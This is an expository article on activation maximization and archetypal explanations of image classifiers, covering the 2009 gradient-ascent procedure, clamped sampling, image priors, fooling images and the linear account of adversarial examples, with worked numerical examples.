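# Activation maximization and generative archetypal explanations of image classifiers

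## What an archetypal explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The network learns its rules from labeled photographs, and those rules are spread over millions of numbers that no one can read directly. An archetypal explanation is one attempt to make the rules visible. It shows a picture, either found in a collection or synthesized from scratch, that strongly activates one class of the network or one of its internal parts. For example, to see what a classifier treats as a dog, someone can look at a picture that scores extremely high as a dog.

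The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe how the same technique later revealed neurons that respond to faces, and even to one particular actress. An artificial network is much easier to study than a cat's brain, because an experimenter can record every neuron at once and calculate which change to the image would make a given neuron fire more strongly.

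### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network of eight layers. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with labels for 1,000 classes, including the Pomeranian, a small, fluffy dog. The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer slides 96 small filters, each a grid of weights, across this square. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. Each filter thus produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The next four layers each do the same to the output of the layer before, and the last three combine the results into one score per class. Zeiler and Fergus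 found that channels in the second layer responded to corners and colored edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects.

A unit is any number in or at the end of this chain that an experimenter might want to raise, such as the activation of a single neuron at one position, the average of a channel, or a class score. It can also be a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, which corresponds to a direction in the space of those activations. Single neurons are not necessarily the natural choice of unit. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that the images that most activate a random direction have as much in common as those that most activate a single neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports that random directions often seem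 interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do.

The score for class $c$, written $S_c$, is its logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The difference matters as soon as one tries to maximize something. Suppose there are only two classes, "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball", with a logit of 5 each. Both have a probability of 50 percent. If the second logit falls to 0, the probability of "Pomeranian" climbs to 99.3 percent although the picture has become no more like a Pomeranian. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized logits for this reason, and they found the images from maximizing probabilities less striking. *Feature Visualization* offers a second possible reason, that the softmax is simply harder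 to optimize through. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the image $x$ gives some support to both:

$$\nabla_x \log P_c = (1-P_c)\,\nabla_x S_c - \sum_{k\neq c} P_k\,\nabla_x S_k$$

The second term pushes the rival classes down, and the whole expression shrinks toward zero as $P_c$ approaches one. But logits also have a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to raise the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. This is a reason to use the probability when the goal is to see what distinguishes a class from similar ones.

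The symbol $\nabla_x$ denotes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which almost every method of synthesis depends on. For a unit with activation $a(x)$, the gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, $\partial a/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the activation changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight adjustments during training, produces all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Synthesis keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead.

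Simonyan and colleagues explain what the gradient means using a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$. Its gradient is the weight vector $w_c$, which is the same for every image, and the size of each weight gives the importance of the pixel it multiplies. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes the class score well only near the image where it is computed.

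### Why this label, and what the class looks like in general

An attribution explains one prediction by marking the parts of the input that mattered, such as the parts of a photograph that led a network to label it "Pomeranian". Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's output at each position. The probability of the right class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Simonyan and colleagues get a comparable map from a single gradient computed at the input image, keeping the largest absolute value across the three color channels at each pixel.

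The other question is what makes this network's "Pomeranian" logit large in general, rather than for a particular photograph. The answer is an archetype, an input that makes the logit very large. It might show a pointed face surrounded by fluffy fur. If enough of the training photographs contained a tennis ball, it might also show one, which would be worth knowing before relying on the classifier. The search for an archetype also uses the gradient, but it repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and recomputes it at the new image. Simonyan and colleagues ran both procedures on one network.

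*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) argues that finding an archetype of a class and explaining the classification of a particular photograph are different problems. Suppose we try to make the archetype local by adding a penalty $\eta\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$ that keeps the search close to a given photograph $x_0$. As $\eta$ grows, the result converges to $x_0$ itself, which tells us nothing new. Explaining the classification of $x_0$ requires identifying which of its features count toward the class.

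Each kind of answer also lacks information that the other can supply. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show an attribution map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlights the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether color or shape was decisive. An archetype can show what a unit responds to, but not whether that unit contributed to a given prediction. One remedy is to use both. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pairs a picture of what excites each channel with an estimate of how much that channel contributed to the class score. The reader can then see that a floppy-ear channel supported the label "Labrador retriever", whereas an attribution map alone would only highlight the side of the head.

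### Names for the method, and a different method with a similar name

Activation maximization is the search for an input that maximizes a unit's activation. Most researchers call it feature visualization when the aim is a picture that people can understand. The resulting image is called a preferred input, a preferred stimulus or a class prototype. Researchers use the terminology loosely. *Feature Visualization* notes that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Montavon and colleagues reserve "explanation" for attribution and call a prototype an "interpretation" of the class.

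"Prototype" has a second sense. Some classifiers compare patches of a new image with stored patches from training images and add up the similarities to reach a decision. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which deals with such networks, calls the stored patches prototypes. These prototypes are part of the classifier, whereas an investigator produces an archetype afterwards, for a classifier that may have no such prototypes.

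Archetypal analysis is a different method again. Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman proposed it in 1994 as a way to summarize a set of data by a few extreme points. Each data point $x_i$ is approximately a mixture of archetypes $z_j$, and each archetype is in turn a mixture of data points:

$$x_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij} z_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i \beta_{ji} x_i$$

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and sum to one. The method does not involve a unit or maximize an activation, and its archetypes always lie within the region that the data span. Activation maximization has no such constraint and often produces images far from any real photograph.

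A literature search is likely to return both, because researchers now apply archetypal analysis to the activations inside vision networks. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make sparse autoencoders more consistent. These are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a dictionary of recurring directions. Two training runs of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same data can give largely different dictionaries, and requiring every direction to be a mixture of real activations makes the runs agree much better. *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes convolutional networks and vision transformers layer by layer and describes individual decisions as mixtures of extreme points.

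### Picking an archetype from a collection

The simplest way to get an archetype is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep those with the highest activations. Researchers commonly show the top nine. These dataset examples are real photographs, so any odd textures in them are not artifacts of optimization. An investigator can also look at lower-ranked images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all to see where it stops responding.

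But a collection is finite, and the image that would best reveal the unit's behavior may not be in it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat this complaint in a study that includes a vision transformer, so it isn't limited to the older networks that first prompted it. The nine images that excite the unit most may also all be of one kind, even if several kinds excite it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit that responds to lions as well as people, which nine human portraits would not show.

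The more basic problem is that a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch is responding to the bird or the branch. Zeiler and Fergus found an example of this problem in the fifth layer of their network. The top nine patches for one channel seemed to have little in common, but tracing the activation back to the pixels showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in the foreground.

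A high activation does not prove that a unit is important to the prediction either. Achtibat and colleagues find that the images that activate a unit most strongly are not always the ones for which the network uses it. They propose ranking images by the unit's relevance to the prediction instead. The same doubt applies to synthetic images, which are also optimized for high activation.

### Synthesizing one

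In 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the alternative of starting from an arbitrary image and changing its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. In principle, if only the bird matters to the unit, the gradient does not favor adding a branch. The search needs no photographs, which helps when the training set is private, and *Prototype Generation* (2023) adds that it can expose failures that no test set has an example of. It can also combine targets, for instance by raising two units' activations together to see how the units interact.

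Activation maximization lacks variety, since a run usually yields one extreme image. Zeiler and Fergus object that such an optimum gives no information about which changes the unit would tolerate. In practice, synthetic images and dataset examples work well as checks on each other. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, whose first synthetic image contained eyes and downward curves and suggested the top of a dog's head. Further runs, with an added term that pushed the images apart, produced some without eyes, so fur seemed the better guess. The dataset examples supported this guess, and one of them was a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Since 2020, several groups have run experiments comparing how useful the two kinds of image are to people.

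The serious difficulty is that an unrestricted search tends not to produce a recognizable picture. Nguyen and colleagues start from random pixels, follow the gradient for "bell pepper" in a standard ImageNet classifier, and arrive at an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like colored noise. This adversarial example accurately reflects the classifier's behavior, but it is no use to a human reader.

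So researchers add an image prior, which is anything that makes the search prefer natural-looking images, from a simple penalty on harsh pixel values to a second network trained on photographs. *Feature Visualization* places the options on a scale. At one end there is no prior, and the search produces noise. Toward the other end, the prior is so strong that the search amounts to picking images from the dataset, and the branch appears with the bird again. Montavon and colleagues synthesized an image of each handwritten digit for one small network, under three priors of different strength. The network classified every image with full certainty, but only the two priors learned from data gave sharp, realistic digits. No one could have used the classifier's output alone to decide which of the three to trust.

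They advise choosing the prior according to the purpose of the explanation. Someone who trusts the classifier and wants to learn what a class looks like should worry about a prior that is too weak, because the search may then settle on images far from any real member of the class. A prior that fits its data too closely is the danger when checking the classifier for faults, since it will produce a realistic Pomeranian whether or not the network has learned what one looks like.

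## The original activation maximization procedure, 2009

In 2009, researchers could easily visualize the first layer of a neural network, but they had no general way to visualize the layers above it. A first-layer unit has one weight for every pixel, so its filter can be displayed as a picture. Filters learned from handwritten digits often resembled pen strokes, and those learned from photographs resembled edges. A second-layer unit's weights multiply the outputs of first-layer units instead of pixels, so displaying them directly doesn't produce a recognizable picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted a method that could show a unit from any layer as an image and would work on most kinds of network.

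Erhan and colleagues studied two kinds of network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each a pair of layers with symmetric connections between them. The lowest pair learns to generate data like the training images, the next pair learns to generate data like the hidden activity of the pair below, and so on. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input after noise has corrupted part of it. Both kinds learn from images without labels, so the published pictures show internal units rather than classes. Erhan and colleagues report that the procedure gave similar results after supervised training.

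### The objective and the search

The method looks for the image that solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x\ \text{s.t.}\ \lVert x\rVert=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta,x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed. The norm $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. "Activation" means the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, before the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Using the value before the sigmoid helps the search because the sigmoid is almost flat at high values, so its gradient there is close to zero.

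The norm constraint is necessary because the problem may otherwise have no solution. If a unit is linear, $h = w^\top x + b$, doubling the image doubles the weighted sum, so a search could raise the activation without limit by increasing the contrast. With the norm fixed at $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w^\top x \le \rho\lVert w\rVert$, with equality only when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$. The solution is $x^* = \rho\,w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the filter rescaled. For example, if an image has two pixels and the unit's weights are (3, 4), the best image of norm 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For first-layer units, the method therefore gives the picture that researchers were already using, but it also applies to units that have no filter to print.

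For a deeper unit there is no such formula, and the activation can have many local maxima. Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Draw every pixel of $x$ independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step in that direction, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial h_{ij}/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
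4. Rescale $x$ so that its norm equals $\rho$, the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases any more, or until the number of updates reaches a preset limit.
6. Do all of this from nine random starts and keep the result with the highest activation.

For the linear unit, a starting input of (1, 0) gives an activation of 3. The gradient is (3, 4), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the input to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.956, 0.294), with an activation of 4.04. A second round gives (0.875, 0.484), with an activation of 4.56, and further rounds approach (0.6, 0.8). For the real networks, one learning rate worked for all the units in a layer.

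Rescaling controls the overall strength of the image but not the range of each pixel, so the result can contain negative values, unlike a photograph. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels of digit images between 0 and 1 and got worse results. They argued that they were looking for something like a filter, which need not be a valid image. The norm constraint is therefore the only image prior, and it is very weak because it doesn't favor smooth pictures over noise. Any structure in the result comes from the unit and the random start. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi still state the same maximization and update rule, though without the norm constraint.

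### Earlier work on optimal inputs

Others had already used backpropagation to change a network's input instead of its weights. *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* describes an algorithm that adjusts the input until a network with fixed weights gives a specified output, and illustrates it by running a text-to-speech network backward to try to spell words from their sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, found that the resulting input is not unique and depends on the starting point. These methods adjust the input to match a given output rather than to maximize a unit's activation.

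A closer precedent comes from computational neuroscience. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied units whose response is a quadratic function of the image,

$$g(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top H x + f^\top x + c$$

and computed the image of fixed norm that maximizes it. Because the function is quadratic, they could find the global maximum with a simple one-dimensional search. They applied the method to units that had learned from moving patches of natural images, and almost every optimal image was a small striped patch that fades toward its edges, much like the preferred stimuli of cells in the primary visual cortex.

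Berkes and Wiskott also explain why the choice of norm matters. The linear term dominates at a very small norm, where the optimal image resembles $f$, and the quadratic term dominates at a very large one. For example, if $g = a^2 + b$ for a two-pixel image $(a, b)$, the optimal image at any norm $r$ up to 0.5 is $(0, r)$. At norm 5, the optimal images are (±4.97, 0.5), and the first pixel accounts for nearly all of the norm. Berkes and Wiskott usually set the norm to the mean norm of the inputs so that the result would be representative of a typical input, and Erhan and colleagues did the same.

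An image of typical norm can still be untypical in every other way. Berkes and Wiskott warn that the optimal image may lie in a region of input space where real inputs are rare. Other images would then activate the unit more often and might describe it better. An activation far outside the unit's normal range would be a sign of this problem.

### What the experiments found

Erhan and colleagues used two datasets. One was an extended version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The extended version had 2.5 million images, each 28 by 28 pixels, including randomly distorted copies. The other dataset had 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

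The researchers' main result, which they call very surprising, is that for most units, nearly all of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. Because a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input, one would expect the searches to get stuck in different places. The researchers concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units of these networks tend to have a single dominant maximum. The evidence is mostly visual. They print the results of all nine starts for only four units per dataset, all in the third layer of the autoencoder, and give no numbers for the spread of the activations.

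The patterns became more complex with depth. Some third-layer units of the digit networks gave shapes that looked almost like digits. On natural patches, the autoencoder had units that detected corners in its second and third layers, and the belief network had a mixture of edge-like features and gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, in its second layer. Someone who saw only the belief network's first layer might have dismissed it as a poor model of natural images, because the filters there lacked the clean edges that researchers expected.

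A pattern that excites one unit might also excite many others. To check for this, Erhan and colleagues gave the network the pattern found for each unit $i$, recorded the output of every unit $j$ after the sigmoid, and arranged the values in a grid. They then normalized each unit's column to discount units that fire for very many patterns. The diagonal stood out, which means the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. However, the normalization hides how many units fired for nearly every pattern, and a pattern could still have excited one of those units more strongly than the unit it was made for.

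### Sampling with one unit switched on

A deep belief network can also generate images, which suggests another way to see what a unit stands for, by switching it on and looking at the images the network generates. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, had done this with class labels. The accompanying *Explanation of the digit movies* describes their digit network, which has ten label units and 2,000 top-level units, all connected to the rest of the network through a layer of 500. They fixed ("clamped") one label and ran Gibbs sampling, which updates the top layers in turn, setting each layer's units randomly on or off with probabilities that depend on the other layer. After 1,000 rounds, a single pass down the network turned the state into an image of the chosen digit.

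Erhan and colleagues clamped a single hidden unit $h$ to 1 instead. They ran the same alternating updates between the unit's layer and the one below, and generated an image with a downward pass every 100 rounds. The images are samples from $p(x \mid h=1)$, the network's distribution over images given that the unit is on. One can display many of them or average them, and the number of samples is almost the only setting to tune. This is an early example of a generative archetype, since the images come from a model of the data and the unit only conditions what that model generates.

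The two methods are related through Bayes' rule:

$$p(h=1\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid h=1)\;p(h=1)}{p(x)}$$

The left side is the probability that the unit turns on when the network receives the image $x$. This probability rises with the activation, so activation maximization looks for approximately the image that makes it largest. Suppose $p(x\mid h=1)$ is concentrated on one image $x^+$. Every sample is then $x^+$, and so is the average. The right side is zero everywhere except at $x^+$, so maximization must also return $x^+$. Erhan and colleagues add that the two methods should give very similar results whenever $p(x\mid h=1)$ is sufficiently concentrated compared with $p(x)$.

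When this condition fails, the denominator can make the methods favor very different images. Suppose a unit is on 10 percent of the time. Image A makes up 20 percent of all the images the model generates and 60 percent of those generated with the unit on. Image B makes up only 0.1 percent of all images and 1 percent of those with the unit on. Clamped sampling will produce A sixty times as often as B. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that the unit is on is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3 for A and 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 1 for B, so maximization picks B.

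Taking logarithms separates the two influences on a sampled picture:

$$\log p(x\mid h=1) = \log p(h=1\mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(h=1)$$

The first term on the right measures how strongly the image activates the unit, the second measures how natural the image is according to the model, and the last is the same for all images. Activation maximization uses only the first term. In a belief network, the first two terms come from the same trained network, whereas many later methods take the second from a separate generator.

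Samples looked like members of the dataset, while activation maximization produced what looked like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might represent the unit more accurately, because each sample also depends on all the other units in the network. On natural image patches, the samples for each unit showed roughly one pattern. On MNIST, there seemed to be one or two patterns per unit, so the average of a unit's samples looked like a digit or two digits on top of each other.

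Sampling also works on fewer models. It requires a generative model, which rules out the autoencoder, and Erhan and colleagues could not use it on the belief network after supervised training. The alternating updates can move too slowly between different kinds of image, so that the samples miss some of them.

### Adding up the filters of the layer below

A simpler method already existed for second-layer units. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained a belief network with 400 first-layer units on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They drew each second-layer unit as a sum of the first-layer filters connected to it, weighted by connection strength. The results included long contours, corners and junctions of edges. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* extended this method to a third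 layer, in a network whose layers learned edges, then object parts, then whole objects.

The method is fast, but someone has to decide how many filters to include. Erhan and colleagues settled on 100 by eye. Using only the strongest few can give a misleading picture, since it ignores the rest of the layer. The method also skips the nonlinearity between the layers, and the gradient shows what this omits. For a second-layer unit $h = v^\top s(Wx)$, where $W$ holds the first-layer weights, $v$ the unit's own weights and $s$ is the sigmoid, the gradient is

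$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^\top \operatorname{diag}\big(s(Wx)\,(1-s(Wx))\big)\,W$$

For a blank image, every sigmoid equals 0.5, so every entry on the diagonal is 0.25 and the gradient is proportional to $v^\top W$, the weighted sum of all the filters. The linear combination therefore gives the direction of gradient ascent's first step from a blank image. As the image gets stronger, the first-layer units begin to saturate. A unit whose weighted sum has reached 5 has a diagonal entry of 0.0066, so its filter contributes about 1/38 as much to the gradient as it did at the start. The linear combination ignores this change, which gradient ascent accounts for at every step.

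Erhan and colleagues compared all three methods on the second layer of a belief network. The averaged samples for MNIST almost always had the shape of a digit. The linear combination seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximization found. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns, and the researchers preferred it, but they acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the pictures.

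### When there is more than one maximum

Different restarts can reach different local maxima. Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging them, choosing the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all, and chose the highest in their own experiments. The average can have a much lower activation than the maxima. For example, suppose a unit has activation $|2a| + b$ on a two-pixel image $(a, b)$. Among images of norm 1, it has two maxima, (0.894, 0.447) and (−0.894, 0.447), each with an activation of 2.236. Their average is (0, 0.447), which has an activation of 0.447, a fifth of that at either maximum. Rescaling the average to norm 1 gives (0, 1), which has an activation of 1, lower than that of any other nearby image of norm 1.

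Averaging is reasonable only if the solutions are nearly alike. It failed similarly in a real network, where averaging samples produced the two superimposed digits. The search seems less prone to such blends. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that activation maximization often produces one kind of image or the other, even when it starts from a mixture of two. Choosing the highest activation would avoid the blend in the two-pixel example but would hide half of what the unit responds to. Of the three options, only displaying both maxima describes this unit correctly.

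The same example shows that restarts can agree even when there is a second maximum. The 2009 procedure draws every starting pixel from the range 0 to 1, so $a$ starts out positive. The gradient there is (2, 1), and every run ends at (0.894, 0.447). No number of restarts would find the other maximum. The starts in the actual experiments also had only positive pixels, which limited them to a narrow range of directions. Two images of such noise typically point only about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in a space of 784 pixels are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. Erhan and colleagues therefore observed agreement only among searches that began in one region of the space of images.

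Even a unit with a single maximum can respond strongly to changed versions of its optimal image, and Berkes and Wiskott measured which changes reduce the response least. They started from each optimal image and moved away from it at constant norm in the directions where the response falls most slowly, which they called the unit's invariances. For one unit, shifting the stripes sideways until the new image was at right angles to the original still left 99.6 percent of the maximum response. When the orientation of the stripes changed instead, the response fell below 80 percent at 55 degrees. The optimal image alone does not show that the position of the stripes hardly matters and their orientation does. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the analysis to arbitrary networks by approximating the activation around its maximum with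 a quadratic function. In that paper, some units with random weights also had grating-like optimal images, but their invariances were often messy, while those of trained units corresponded to recognizable changes such as shifts and rotations.

When Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels in the 2009 study, restarts of the search no longer converged to a single maximum, and clamped sampling produced such varied images that their average was meaningless. They suspected that both methods had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple to model. They thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit for larger images, but hoped that convolutional networks would make good visualizations possible again. Depth may add to the difficulty, because more invariant units respond to a wider range of images. *Measuring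 Invariances in Deep Networks* reports that features become more invariant in higher layers, modestly in stacked autoencoders and substantially in convolutional belief networks.

Restarts are harder to interpret in later, larger networks. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge to similar images, even though some units respond to several kinds of image. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) tests this on VGG, a widely used image classifier, by adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images. Even for the least invariant of the 256 units in one layer, the added term doubled the measured diversity while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of the maximum. The images also looked significantly more varied than those from random restarts alone, so the restarts had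 missed much of what these units respond to.

Searches can also reach similar activations with different images. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes searches on CaffeNet, another image classifier, that used an image generator and no gradients. Across ten random starts, the standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10 percent of its value, but the images differed in their pixels. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two searches have found the same image.

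## Class images from large networks and priors written by hand, 2013 to 2017

The 2009 procedure had already had difficulty with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, but in 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network that had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.2 million photographs. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Supervised training made it easy to choose a unit, since each class has its own output. An earlier group had used a network trained without labels, and had needed a separate set of labeled images to find which neuron corresponded to a class.

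The search solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; S_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and the second term, called an L2 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues express each pixel as a difference from the average training image. They start from all zeros and add the average image back at the end.

Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the image, whereas the penalty lowers the objective as the norm grows. For a linear score $w^\top x + b$, the gradient of the objective is $w - 2\lambda x$, which is zero at $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$. With the weights (3, 4) from the earlier example, $\lambda = 2.5$ gives (0.6, 0.8), the same image as fixing the norm at 1. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives (3, 4), the same pattern at five times the contrast. So the penalty limits the contrast but does not favor smooth patterns over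 noise.

Maximizing the logit instead of the softmax probability keeps the search from merely lowering the scores of other classes. It also works better with the penalty, because the gradient of the softmax probability shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches one, while the penalty keeps pulling every pixel toward the average image. A search that maximized the probability would therefore stop at a fainter picture.

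The resulting images contained recognizable parts of objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but did not look like photographs. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a single image mixes different aspects of a class, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* later described the problem of ostrich heads without bodies.

### Images that fool the classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that a person could not recognize but that an ImageNet classifier labeled with near certainty. They had hoped the images would be recognizable.

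The evolutionary search needs no gradient. It stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. In each round, it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The mutated image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher probability.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores three numbers for every pixel and starts from random noise. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence across classes was 21.59 percent, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 percent. The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. Since this network is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, it tends to produce repeated and symmetrical patterns. Images encoded this way reached a median confidence of 88.11 percent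 after 5,000 generations. The classifier's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3 percent overall and 86.7 percent on those it classified correctly.

For gradient ascent, the researchers started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until that probability reached 99.99 percent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding an L2 penalty made them somewhat clearer, but the classifier's average confidence was still 98.6 percent, so its scores differed little between the clearer images and the less clear ones.

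The evolved images contained features of their classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. A second network of the same design, trained from different random weights, gave 64 percent of the images the same label. Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was about 20 percent. Much of what the search exploited was therefore common to several classifiers.

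Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network on ImageNet with 9,000 fooling images added as an extra class, and the median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable images with the same encoding into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect a style of drawing. For a classifier of handwritten digits, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

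The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier learns only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. Training divides the space of all images into regions, one for each class, and the region for "baseball" may be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of baseballs occupy. The classifier assigns high confidence to a point deep inside the region, even if that point is far from any photograph. A model of $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could identify such points as implausible, but in 2014 no such model worked well at the scale of ImageNet.

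### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers a simpler account based on the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) considers a linear score $w^\top x$ and a change that moves every input value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert w_i\rvert = \varepsilon\, n\, m$$

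where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and every value moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. On a screen, a change of 0.01 is only two or three of the 256 brightness levels. Yet if the other logits stay the same, a rise of 15 multiplies the odds of the class by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. A class with a probability of 0.1 percent would climb to 99.97 percent.

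The effect on the score depends heavily on the direction of the change. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or 0.04. Random noise therefore has almost no effect on such a score, while gradient ascent directly finds the pattern of the same strength that has the greatest effect.

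Researchers disagree about how far this linear account explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is roughly linear around an input. It found that photographs and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports some experimental support for the linear account but notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. The arithmetic shows that imperceptible changes can be enough to alter a classification, though other causes may matter as much in a real classifier.

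It also doesn't explain why fine, high-frequency patterns dominate the images. *Feature Visualization* attributes these partly to layers that skip positions or pool neighboring values, because backpropagation through each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers another, tentative explanation. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges only 5.4. Fine edges may therefore need larger connection weights to influence the second layer as much as coarse ones. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, which would exaggerate fine detail in the gradient.

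### Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels

In photographs, neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so an obvious remedy is to penalize differences between them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did so with a penalty called total variation:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

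They were trying to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations, which differs from maximizing a unit but requires the same kind of prior. They also replaced the L2 penalty with the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. A pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to this penalty, instead of four times as much, so the penalty mainly restrains extreme values.

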